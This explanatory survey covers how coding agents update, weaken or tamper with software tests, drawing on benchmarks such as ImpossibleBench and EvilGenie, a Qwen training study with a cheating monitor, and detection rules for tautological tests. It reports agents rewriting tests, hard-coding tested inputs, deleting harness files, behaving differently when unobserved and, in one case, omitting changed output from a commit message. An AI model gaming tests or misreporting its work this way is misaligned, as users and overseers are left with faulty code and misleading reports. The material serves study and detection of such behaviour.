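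A reader can sometimes tell from an agent's log whether a test update was legitimate or tampering. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a task in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds. A local script timed the program and compared its output with a stored baseline, much like a golden file. The automatic checks before merging did neither. The instructions were to leave the change as a draft and undo it if the attempt failed.

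In one run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the baseline was meant to stay fixed, and it rejected the idea of changing the calculation and updating the baseline. Much later it wrote that the merge checks wouldn't compare the output, and it submitted a version that ran in about 143 milliseconds but matched only 7.7% of the baseline. It described the speed gain in the commit message but left out the changed output. The researchers saw this behaviour in 2 of 77 runs.

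Few logs are this explicit. The same post found that models often misreport their work after reasoning that shows no sign of a plan, such as "Let me summarize what I've done." So although a log can show that a shortcut was deliberate, the lack of a stated plan doesn't show that the mistake was honest. Most measurements of tampering avoid this problem by counting what agents did, whatever the reason.

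### How well agents make legitimate updates

*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, the source of the jsoup example, measured this on 314 code changes from ten Java projects. Agents received the new code with the old tests and had to update the tests. The researchers checked whether the agents had edited the same tests as the projects' developers. The table gives averages for seven combinations of agent and model. Precision is the share of the agents' edits that matched a developer's edit, and recall is the share of the developers' edits that the agents also made. A new test counted as a match if the agent added it to the right file.

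| What the developers did | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired a failing test | 53% | 68% | 59.9% |
| Added a new test | 64% | 45% | 52.9% |
| Updated an outdated test that still passed | 31% | 42% | 35.8% |

The neglected test in jsoup shows why the last group is hard. The change affected how the library lays out web pages, but this test removed line breaks before comparing the text, so it passed with either layout. The developer rewrote it to compare the full text.

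The agent and model made little difference, with overall F1 scores between 45.7% and 49.4%. A simple program that selected every test calling the changed code found 59% of the outdated passing tests, more than any agent. It also wrongly selected over 39,000 tests, which made its list unusable without further filtering.

Agents edited too much as well as too little. Where a developer had changed a single test, the agents changed about 3.6 on average. Some of the extra edits may have been improvements, since developers don't update everything they should.

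The benchmark doesn't test whether agents can recognise when an update is wrong. The researchers told the agents to make the tests "reflect current source behavior" and forbade changes to the code, which was reasonable because developers had already accepted the code. But an agent that followed the same instruction with the faulty `order_total` would write 120 into the test.

#### Passing on the new code and failing on the old

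*TESTEVO-BENCH* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) sets a stricter standard for new tests, which must pass on the new code and fail on the old. If the change corrects the discount, the test that expects 108 meets this standard because the old code returned 120. A test with prices of 30 and 20 passes on both versions, since neither gives a discount on a total of 50. Wang and colleagues call such a test redundant. It may still be a good test, but it doesn't check the change.

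| Agent and model | New tests that succeed | Redundant new tests | Updated tests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.5% | 19.9% | 74.4% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.5% | 19.9% | 74.6% |
| SWE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 17.4% | 65.6% |
| SWE-Agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.6% | 19.2% | 73.9% |

The third combination's lower redundancy is misleading because it delivered no usable test in 14.1% of cases. For every agent, roughly one in five tests that passed on the new code was redundant. Success with new tests fell gradually on more recent code changes. Wang and colleagues think this may be because the models had trained mostly on older code.

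The standard rules out vacuous tests, which pass on every version, but still allows fault-enforcing ones. If a change introduced the discount bug, the old code would return 108 and the new code 120. A test that expects 120 would fail on the old code, pass on the new code and count as a success. The benchmark avoids most such cases by using changes that real projects had accepted. A team that applied the standard to its agents' unreviewed changes would not have that protection.

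For updates to existing tests, success means only that the test passes on the new code. In one task, a trading program adds a date to a status message, and the agent must add it to the expected text, which is a legitimate update like the renamed field. An agent that deleted the failing assertion would also count as successful, although the mutation score, the share of planted faults that the tests catch, might reveal the deletion. The updated tests that passed caught about 45% of the faults planted in the relevant code.

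### Tampering during training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In programming tasks, the reward usually depends on whether tests pass. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models used an automated reviewer to search logs of Qwen-Turbo's attempts for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. One was test-oracle tampering, which covers changes to tests, fixtures, snapshots and golden files.

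| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the test oracle | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the grading program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the change to the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
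| All attempts | | 60.0% |

Changing the tests makes a pass less likely. The Qwen team explains this by saying it had already protected the training environment against several known shortcuts. The grade comes from running the task's own tests on the agent's finished change, so an agent that rewrites an expected value in its working copy has probably gained nothing and still has a faulty function.

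The agents that tampered were also probably struggling already. An agent whose code passes has little reason to change a test, so tampering should be concentrated in the harder tasks. The 13-point gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of tampering on success. It does show that a model can keep altering tests at a low rate in an environment where this seldom helps.

#### Penalising shortcuts

The team then trained another version of Qwen-Turbo with a monitor that read each attempt's full log, including commands, network use and edited files. If the log matched a known pattern of cheating, the model received a penalty. Periodically, an automated reviewer examined new attempts for shortcuts that the monitor had missed, and the team added them to the monitor's list of known patterns. The table shows average results on three sets of real programming problems.

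| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, with nothing flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. Anyone who looked only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, although it produced a third fewer clean solutions.

These figures provide little evidence about test tampering in particular, because the patterns the team lists mostly concern finding a published solution, such as opening the original pull request. The team also used the same monitor to penalise the model and to measure its behaviour, so the model may partly have learned to avoid whatever the monitor recognised. Updating the list during training reduces this problem but does not remove it.

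### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) presents tasks that an honest agent cannot pass. It alters the tests of existing programming problems to contradict the written specification. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, as if the test for `order_total` required 109 instead of 108. The "conflicting" version adds the wrong expectation next to the right one, so the test would require both 108 and 109.

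Zhong and colleagues told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Agents could still edit the test files and had up to ten submissions, with feedback on failures. They counted any pass as cheating.

GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short contest problems. On SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from large projects, it cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on similar shares of the conflicting tasks, 49% and 50%. More capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

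Models also differed in how they cheated. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of cases. OpenAI's models often left the tests alone and made the program behave differently when tested. Making the test files read-only therefore helped most with models like Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then did worse on ordinary problems.

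Under the criteria above, some of this cheating consists of correct edits made without permission. An agent that changes 109 back to 108 has repaired the test. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, make this objection and call such repairs arguably desirable. The objection is somewhat persuasive for the Claude models, which mostly edited tests. It is much less persuasive for GPT-5's 76%, because on the one-off tasks OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases for the tested inputs. Those special cases leave the wrong test in place and make the code wrong too.

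Even for the repairs, the agents were clearly instructed to report the problem. A user who forbids test edits may have reasons the agent can't see, such as another team relying on the file.

### Shortcuts on problems that agents can solve

Gabor and colleagues tested whether agents also cheat when an honest solution exists. They gave agents 154 hard contest problems, each in a folder with the problem statement, a solution file, some of the test cases and the program that runs them. The agents could read and edit everything in the folder. The researchers held back other test cases and used several methods to detect cheating, and people reviewed the flagged attempts.

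In nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The researchers call these ambiguous and report them separately.

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **145 clear problems:** solved honestly | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Stored test answers or changed the testing files | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Used a rule that works only for some inputs | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
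| **9 ambiguous problems:** stored test answers | 4 | 3 | 2 |

On the clear problems, each agent cheated in the strict sense one to three times. Claude Code much more often submitted a partial solution, such as one that solves small cases properly and returns a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues count this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking (getting the reward without doing the task), because it may be the model's best effort.

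Gemini's file changes show how hard it is to judge intent. In five of the clear problems, it deleted the testing program, but only after its solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to Gemini being trained to clean up its own temporary files. In another case, it rewrote the testing program because it believed the program handled input wrongly, and it also removed the time limit. The researchers counted this as reward hacking, although the submitted solution was correct and passed the original tests.

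Nine ambiguous problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the results contrast with those of *ImpossibleBench*, where GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5% on altered contest problems with a similar set of tools. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to store an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is plainly wrong.

### Rates across successive models

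Laboratories have begun to report such rates themselves. According to Gabor and colleagues, Anthropic used coding tasks prone to reward hacking and flagged 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts but only 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. They also cite the independent evaluator METR, which found reward hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 attempts (2.3%).

Rates on impossible coding tasks are much higher in Anthropic's tests, according to the technology site All Things How and *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview.

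| Model | No special instruction | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All of these rates are multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been as few as 40 attempts per model. If so, the difference between 45% and 37.5% is only three attempts. The drop from 37.5% to 12.5% under instruction is less likely to be due to chance. It suggests that Opus 4.7 is better than Opus 4.6 at obeying a ban on cheating, but no less likely to cheat without one. These rates may not apply to newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic called its most capable model in a September 2026 *System Card*.

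Gabor and colleagues also tested ten models on a fixed set of their own problems, using the same simple agent program. The models ranged from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They found no significant overall trend over time, though cheating rates fell across Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that the problems stayed the same while the models improved. A stronger model solves more of these problems honestly and has fewer occasions to cheat, so it may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

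### Why agents tamper

#### Reward for passing tests

The most direct evidence that rewards train models to take shortcuts comes from the Qwen team's training run without a monitor. Late in that run, the share of attempts that passed the tests could stay high while the share that passed without shortcuts fell sharply. The training process rewarded both kinds of pass equally.

This explains shortcuts in general better than changes to tests. In the team's data, attempts with a tampered oracle passed less often than average, so the reward should have discouraged them. Tampering could still have increased the reward on the hardest tasks, where honest attempts almost always fail, and the averages would not show it. In a less protected environment, where the agent's own copy of the tests decides the reward, rewriting 108 as 120 in the test would get the same reward as correcting the discount.

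Faulty training tasks may add to the problem. The Qwen team found tasks whose tests required a spelling mistake in the output or checked something unrelated to the request. To earn the reward on such a task, a model must satisfy the test instead of the request.

*Why do models task game* reports that how often DeepSeek V4 Pro took shortcuts depended on whether it believed anyone was checking, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether partial success would earn points. This is evidence that a habit learned this way is not a crude reflex, at least in this model. If other models behave similarly, tests of agents that know they are being watched will underestimate the problem.

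#### Ambiguous instructions

An agent told to follow the specification and pass the tests has no clear instruction for a case where it can't do both. Zhong and colleagues tried four wordings of the instructions on the contest problems where the two conflicted. Under the strictest wording, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from as high as 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%.

Removing the request to pass all tests made little difference, since both models still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest wording worked by telling them to stop and explain if a test was faulty. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with Qwen3.5-27B. The model cheated on 27% of altered problems by default and on 2% after they added a list of principles against reward hacking.

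So unclear instructions account for much of the cheating on short problems. They account for less in large projects, where stricter wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Meek and colleagues expect written principles to lose their effect during long tasks, when an agent has to shorten or discard earlier parts of its record. In the chart task, the model disregarded explicit instructions for handling failure.

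#### Impossible tasks

Agents cheat far more when they have no honest way to pass. Codex stored test answers for one of the 145 clear problems in *EvilGenie* and for four of the nine ambiguous ones. Repeated failure also seems to increase cheating somewhat. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions instead of one, the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

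Impossible tasks can't fully explain the cheating, because all three agents in *EvilGenie* also cheated at least once on a clear problem. Such tasks can also arise by accident in real projects, for example when a project contains the test expecting 120 and forbids changes to tests. An agent that corrects the discount will see that test fail, and can then restore the bug, change the test despite the rule, or leave the test failing and report it.

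Zhong and colleagues let agents that found an error in the task submit a request for human help instead of a solution, which ended the run at once. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, and performance on ordinary problems fell only slightly. It reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

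## How agent-written tests compare with human-written ones

People write weak and circular tests too, so judging whether agents make a test suite worse requires comparing their tests with human-written ones. Banik and colleagues found weak or missing checks in 80.2% of agents' changes to test files. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) found that 6.4% of the tests agents added had no check, compared with 10.6% of the tests people added. The two studies covered the same five agents, but their figures aren't directly comparable because they counted different things, mostly in different periods. Neither study measured how many tests were tautological.

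### Searching the changed lines for assertions

Banik and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents made between December 2024 and July 2025. The pull requests came from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. For each of the 86,156 test files that the agents created or edited, a program searched the added lines for assertions and put the change into one of eight categories.

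| Strength | What the added lines contain | Order-total example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | No assertion | Calls `order_total` and ignores the result |
| Weak | Only checks that something exists | The total is not empty |
| Weak | Only true-or-false checks | `is_valid(total)` is true |
| Weak | Only checks on mocks | The code called the tax service once |
| Weak | Only a snapshot comparison | The total matches the stored one |
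| Strong | A comparison with a value | The total is 108 |
| Strong | A check of an error, a type or the contents of a list | A negative price raises an error |
| Strong | Two or more kinds of strong check | Both of the above |

Few changes had only mock checks or only snapshots, so counting both categories as strong would have lowered the weak share by less than one percentage point.

The 80.2% figure overstates the problem because the program read only the added lines. If an agent changes one import in a test file with twenty exact assertions, the added line has no assertion, so the change is put in the weakest category. New files avoid this problem because all their lines are added. The share of new files with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex made 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly reflects Codex. Even the shares for new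 files are probably a little too low, because the search covered all code in test folders, including helper files that aren't supposed to contain assertions.

Strong checks appeared in 18.2% of the agents' test changes that came with new features, compared with 25.6% of those that came with bug fixes and 24.9% of those in pull requests about testing. A bug fix usually starts from a description of what went wrong, which may make it easier to specify exactly what the test should expect.

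The study has no human comparison group. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of pull requests to compare 179,732 test files from agents with 24,941 from people. They read each Python file in full. Of the agents' assertions, 85.4% were strong, compared with 88.1% of the people's.

The gap between 80% weak and 85% strong is partly due to the unit of measurement. Jhanglani and colleagues counted assertions, so a file with no assertions doesn't lower the strong share. They also counted `assertTrue(is_valid(x))` as strong, which Banik and colleagues would call weak. A full file from an agent's pull request may consist mostly of tests that people wrote earlier, so the method can credit agents with other people's work.

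People's lead of almost three points over agents in the share of strong assertions may not be real. The program couldn't classify 11.6% of the agents' assertions, compared with 1.5% of the people's. Without those, about 97% of the agents' assertions were strong, compared with 89% of the people's. Agents also tried a wider range of awkward inputs, such as zero and empty lists. But their files contained more features that can make a test flaky, such as reading files or using random numbers (0.41 per file, compared with 0.30 for people).

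*Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) used version history to identify who wrote each line of each test in ten TypeScript projects. Tests written entirely by agents had a median of two assertions, compared with one for the other tests. But the number of assertions doesn't measure whether they are correct. A test that records both the subtotal and the total from the faulty `order_total` also has two assertions, and it still asserts the wrong total of 120.

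### Comparing tests in the same project

Most of these comparisons pool many projects, which can give the wrong answer if agents and people tend to work on different projects. Here is an invented example with 100 pull requests from each group.

| Pull requests that include tests | Project A | Project B | Both projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 68 of 100 |
| Agents | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42 of 100 |

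Agents include tests more often than humans do within each project, but less often overall, because most of the agents' work is in the project where tests are rare.

Milanese and colleagues found a milder version of this in 114,134 real pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Agents had helped with 18,375 of them, and every project had at least ten pull requests with agents and ten without. In the pooled data, the two groups changed tests about equally often, in 60.1% of pull requests with agents and 59.4% of those without. But for changes of the same size in a typical project, the figures were 55.0% and 45.8%.

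Agents also added new tests more often than people did, but were less likely to modify or delete old ones. This fits the earlier finding that agents tend to overlook outdated tests that still pass. Such tests could pile up if agents do a growing share of the work, though nobody has followed projects long enough to find out.

#### Tests without any check

Milanese and colleagues checked each added test for an explicit oracle. An assertion, a check on a mock's calls or a declared expected error counted as one, but only if it appeared in the test's own code.

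Of the tests that agents added, 93.6% had an oracle, which is odds of about 14.6 to 1. For tests that people added, the figure was 89.4%, or about 8.4 to 1. The ratio of these odds is about 1.7. The reported odds ratio is 1.71 (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.26), from a statistical model that compares tests of the same length in the same project.

Some of this difference may come from coding style. People more often put their checks in a separate helper function (24.8% of their tests called one, against 20.6% for agents), and the method doesn't count checks inside helpers. Tests without an oracle also clustered in a few pull requests, so a typical pull request had almost none, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

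#### Mocks and weakened tests

In the same data, agents created mocks about as often as people did. The odds ratio was 0.85, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.19, so a modest difference in either direction is possible. In pull requests that changed only tests, agents created mocks more often, with an odds ratio of 2.14. Milanese and colleagues decline to interpret this result because their model couldn't account for differences between pull requests, so the estimate is probably less precise than it appears.

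Hora and Robbes found more mocks in agents' commits. The two results can both be right. Hora and Robbes studied Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and counted any new mock in a test file. Milanese and colleagues studied Java and counted only mocks created inside a single test, which leaves out mocks shared by a group of tests.

It is still unclear whether agents weaken existing tests more than people do. Agents removed or rewrote an assertion in 14.0% of the tests they modified, compared with 13.9% for people. They added or rewrote one more often (23.5%, compared with 19.6% for people). The clearest sign of weakening is that a test loses its oracle, which happened in 458 of the tests agents modified (0.79%) and 1,658 of those people modified (0.49%).

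Agents' higher rate of oracle removal comes from a few projects. In most projects, agents removed oracles less often than people did. They removed them more often in an estimated 22% of projects, and the difference was clear in seven of these. Some of the removals may be harmless, for example if somebody moved the check into a helper function.

These counts also don't show whether an agent wrongly changed an expected value. If it changes the expected total from 108 to 120, the change counts as one assertion removed and one added, and the test still has an oracle.

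### Undoing the change that came with the test

Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, ran tests to see what they could detect instead of counting their assertions. The agent-written tests came from Extractor, a tool that recovers data formats from compiled Apple programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the whole tool over several weeks under Leith's direction, and usually decided when to add a test. Leith has never published the code, so the model can't have memorised tests for it. The human-written tests came from the web framework Django and the data analysis library pandas.

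The main experiment had three steps.

1. Go back to the commit that introduced a test together with a change to the code, and confirm that the test passes.
2. Restore the changed code files to their previous version, leaving the test in place.
3. Run the test again. If it fails, it counts as effective.

| | Extractor (Claude) | Django (people) | pandas (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that failed once the change was undone | 288 of 298 (96.6%) | 342 of 350 (97.7%) | 334 of 350 (95.4%) |
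| Planted faults caught, in the changed code | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Planted faults caught, in all code the test was thought to run | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical flaw | 6 of 298 (2.0%) | 5 of 342 (1.5%) | 1 of 344 (0.3%) |

Leith could rule out, at 95% confidence, that Extractor's rate in the first row was more than 3.3 percentage points below Django's or more than 1.4 points below pandas's. This is good evidence that Extractor's tests protect the current code about as well as the human-written tests do.

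A high score isn't evidence that the current code was right, because the method treats the version after the change as correct. A test that enforces a fault can therefore score as well as one that detects it.

| Change to the code | Test added with it | After undoing the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects "more than 100" to "at least 100" | Expects 108 | The function returns 120, so the test fails | Effective |
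| Wrongly changes "at least 100" to "more than 100" | Expects 120 | The function returns 108, so the test fails | Effective |
| Adds the faulty `order_total` for the first time | Expects 120 | There is no function to call, so the test fails | Effective |

In the last case, even a test with no assertions would count as effective, because it can't run without the function. Leith acknowledges that tests of brand-new functions pass this check trivially. The results for planted faults have the same limitation, as they did for snapshot tests.

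#### Judging each test by reading it

Leith also had AI agents grade every test on seven questions, such as whether its assertion checks the behavior stated in its name or description and whether its setup creates the situation it is meant to test. A flaw counted as critical only if a live run confirmed it and at least two of three other agents agreed. People then checked the critical cases.

One of Claude's flawed tests covered a function that looks up a file by its exact path and, if that fails, by part of its name. The test was meant to show that the exact match comes first, but its setup contained only one file, so both methods found the same file. The test still passed when the exact match was disabled.

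The grading found problems that undoing the change had missed. It marked seven Extractor tests as having weak assertions, and manual checks confirmed a defect in all seven, but five had counted as effective when the change was undone. Eight Extractor tests did not detect the undone change, but four of these had nothing wrong with them.

Leith repeated the grading on Claude's tests in two open-source projects from the software company Red Hat: Quay, which stores packaged software, and AWX, which runs automated administration tasks. In Quay, 24 of 233 tests (10.3%) by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had a critical flaw, compared with 8 of 214 (3.7%) by the 4.6 models. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The newer models are the obvious explanation, though the team's instructions or the difficulty of the work may also have changed.

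The grading offers weaker support for the paper's conclusion that Claude's tests are no worse than people's. Leith could rule out that Extractor's rate of critical flaws was more than 3.2 percentage points above pandas's, but pandas's rate was only 0.3%, so Claude's could still be ten times higher. All the tests by newer Claude models together had 17 critical flaws in 614 tests (2.8%), compared with 6 in 686 (0.9%) for Django and pandas combined. Critical flaws were therefore rare in both groups, and the difference is only a hint because the totals pool very different projects.

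### Tests for problems that the agent had solved

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026), a Microsoft study of whether agents change more than they need to, covers the most recent models. It ran 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on the real issues in SWE-bench Verified. Agents edited test files in 81.5% of the 6,728 successful solutions it examined.

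To find out whether those edits were useful, Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small faults in the code that agents had changed, spread over 271 of the issues. They then ran three sets of tests.

| Tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| Existing tests, from the files the agent later edited | 45.6% |
| Tests the agent added or edited | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's own tests | 77.1% |

The existing tests are an easy standard to beat because they predate the new code. The benchmark's tests, which combine the tests that human developers wrote for each fix with others that already passed, are a harder standard. The agents never saw the benchmark's tests in that form, but agents' tests still caught 102 faults that the benchmark's tests missed, about 5% of all faults.

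This result covers only solutions that the benchmark had already accepted. Goel and colleagues were studying successful work, so they left out the failed attempts, which made up between 11% and 36% of the total depending on the model. Expected values copied from correct code are right, but copying them from faulty code would make the test expect the mistake. Nobody graded the tests in the failed attempts, where this could happen.

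The order of work suggests that agents could often have copied their tests from their code. Of the solutions whose test edits the researchers could trace, 52.0% had all their tests written after the last necessary change to the code, 31.3% had the first tests written in the same step as that change, and 16.7% had at least one written earlier. The agent saw a test fail before the fix and pass afterwards in only 8.7% of them. That share ranged from 38.2% for GPT-6 Astra to zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which seldom edited tests. A test written last isn't necessarily copied, since the agent could also read the issue. But Konstantinou and colleagues found that models wrote less effective tests when they could already see a faulty solution, and an agent that writes its tests last can always see its solution.

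### Why the results differ

| Study | When agents wrote the tests | Compared with | A good test is one that | Could the test that expects 120 count as good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banik and colleagues | December 2024 to July 2025 | Nothing | Has a strong check in its added lines | Yes |
| Milanese and colleagues | January 2025 to April 2026 | People in the same Java projects | Has any check | Yes |
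| Leith | Mostly from February 2026 | Django and pandas | Fails when its change is undone | Yes |
| Goel and colleagues | 2026 | Existing tests and benchmark tests | Catches planted faults | Hardly, since the code was already correct |

The worst figure comes from the earliest period, and the drop in critical flaws in Quay suggests that newer models write better tests. But agents from the same period also differed widely, from 18% to 67% in new files, so a finding about agent-written tests in general may mostly reflect whichever agent dominated the sample. In the Java data, 40% of the agents' pull requests came from the last two months, so those results lean towards newer models.

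The typical project in the Java study had three contributors, three GitHub stars and little more than a year of history. Agent-written tests contain a check more often than human-written tests in such projects, which is a modest achievement. The tests in Django and pandas are much harder to match, because a second person reviews each contribution and many of the tests began with a user's bug report.

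A user who reports that an order of exactly 100 got no discount supplies an expected result that doesn't come from the code. Extractor had no outside users to do this. About 37% of the times Claude wrote or changed its tests came after a bug fix, but the agent had noticed some of those bugs itself. So even if Claude's tests detect later changes as well as human-written ones do, they may be based more often on the agent's own idea of what the code should do.

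Most of the evidence concerns weak tests, and for recent models it doesn't show that agents write many more of them than people do. A circular test that enforces a fault can have an exact assertion, fail when the code change it accompanies is undone, and catch most planted faults, so it would do well on nearly every measure in these studies. Charoosaei and colleagues did count fault-enforcing tests, but only for one small model working on code with planted faults, and without a group of people doing the same task.

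Project histories could supply the missing comparison. When a developer fixes a bug that users have reported, researchers could take the tests added with the faulty code and run them on the corrected version. For example, if fixing a discount calculation requires changing a test's expected total from 120 to 108, the original test was enforcing the bug. Counting how often this happens, separately for tests written by agents and by people in the same projects, would directly measure how common circular tests are in each group.

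## Ways to detect a tautological test

A program can recognise some tautological tests from their text, such as the one that replaces `order_total` with a double. But the test that expects 120 has the same form as the correct one that expects 108. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as how the test changed, how it behaves on other versions of the code, what the agent did before writing it, or what the specification requires.

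### The text of the test

Checks on the text need only the test file and take seconds.

| Rule: flag a test if | Catches | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| It replaces the function it is meant to check | The double for `order_total` | A double for a helper, such as `discounted` | Tests of a large class that replace one slow method |
| It checks only calls to doubles | The call test | The same test with one trivial assertion added | Code whose whole job is to pass on a request |
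| It gets the expected value from the function under test or one of its helpers | `expected = order_total(...)` | A number pasted from the output | Deliberate comparisons, such as the same prices in a different order |
| It expects exactly what its stub returns | A test that only gets its own data back | A stub value that the code alters slightly | Code that should pass the value on unchanged |
| Its assertions depend on an `if` | A test that accepts both success and failure | A loose assertion outside any `if` | Tests that skip a check on some operating systems |

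Bromley gives examples of several of these in *The Problem With Your AI Tests*. One test adds 20% tax to a net price of 1,000 and stores the result as the expected value. It then repeats the calculation and compares the two results, without ever calling the shop's code. Another test requests a refund of 500. It checks the amount if the refund succeeds, but checks only that there is an error code if the refund fails, so it passes even if refunds never work.

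In a third example, a test double returns a customer called Ada, and the test checks that the function's result is also called Ada. Bromley counts this as tautological, which seems too harsh. The real function runs, and the test would fail if that function returned nothing. But the double returns Ada for every request, so the test can't detect whether the function looked up the wrong customer.

Bromley has an agent review new tests against a list of such faults, along with weak assertions and missing edge cases. In one project, the agent found issues in 30% of pull requests, but Bromley doesn't report how many of the findings were false alarms.

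None of these rules flags the test that expects 120.

### The change

A diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes, so it can show that an agent altered an existing expectation. The finished test file can't show this.

| Rule: flag a change if | Catches | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and its expected output change together | A broken discount, with 108 changed to 120 | New tests, which have no earlier expectation | Any intended change in behaviour |
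| It removes or loosens an assertion | `== 108` deleted or changed to `> 0` | One exact value swapped for another | Assertions moved into a helper function |
| It edits a stub, fixture or cassette but not the test | A recorded tax rate changed from 20 to 0.20 | A new stub that was wrong from the start | Corrections to outdated data |
| It deletes or skips a test | A failing test marked "skip" | A test emptied of its content | Tests for a feature that no longer exists |

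The first rule flags far too much ordinary work, because new features and bug fixes often need new expected values. It is much more useful for tasks that shouldn't change the output, such as reorganising code.

*MuMuTestUp* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two updates that weakened a test, only one of which removed an assertion. Both came from ReAccept, an earlier tool that uses a language model to update outdated tests. In the first, a project had changed a web address that one of its functions returns, so the test needed the new address. ReAccept removed the assertion that compared the addresses and left a comment that further assertions might be needed. In the second, a project had renamed the method that turns a setting off. ReAccept deleted the call to the old method but kept the assertion that the setting was off. A program that counts assertions would flag the first update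 but not the second, even though the second test no longer turns anything off.

### Running the test on other code

In a behavioural check, you run the test against different code and see whether the result changes. Suppose an agent was asked to tidy up a correct `order_total` and changed "at least 100" to "more than 100". The table shows the results of three checks on the four tests from the order-total example.

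- **Old code:** run the new test on the version from before the change. It should fail there if it checks something that the change altered.
- **Empty function:** replace the body of `order_total` with code that does nothing. The test should fail.
- **Mutants:** plant three faults, one at a time. The first changes `> 100` to `>= 100`, the second subtracts the tax, and the third divides by the tax factor in place of multiplying.

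| Test | Current, faulty code | Old code | Empty function | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects 108 | Fail | Pass | Not run | Not run |
| Expects 120 | Pass | Fail | Fail | 3 of 3 |
| Checks the call | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0 of 3 |
| Replaces the function | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 of 3 |

All three checks expose the test that replaces the function, and two of them expose the call test. The test that expects 120 fails whenever the output changes, so it gets a perfect score on the three mutants, which return 108, 80 and about 83.33.

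The first mutant is the correct program. The mutation tool can't know this, so it credits the test with catching a fault. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gives the formal definition, in which *p* is the original program and *T* the test suite:

killed(m, T) ⇔ ∃ t ∈ T : output(m, t) ≠ output(p, t)

A mutant *m* counts as killed if at least one test produces a different output on *m* than on the original program *p*. The definition doesn't mention the specification, so the current code serves as the standard even when it is wrong.

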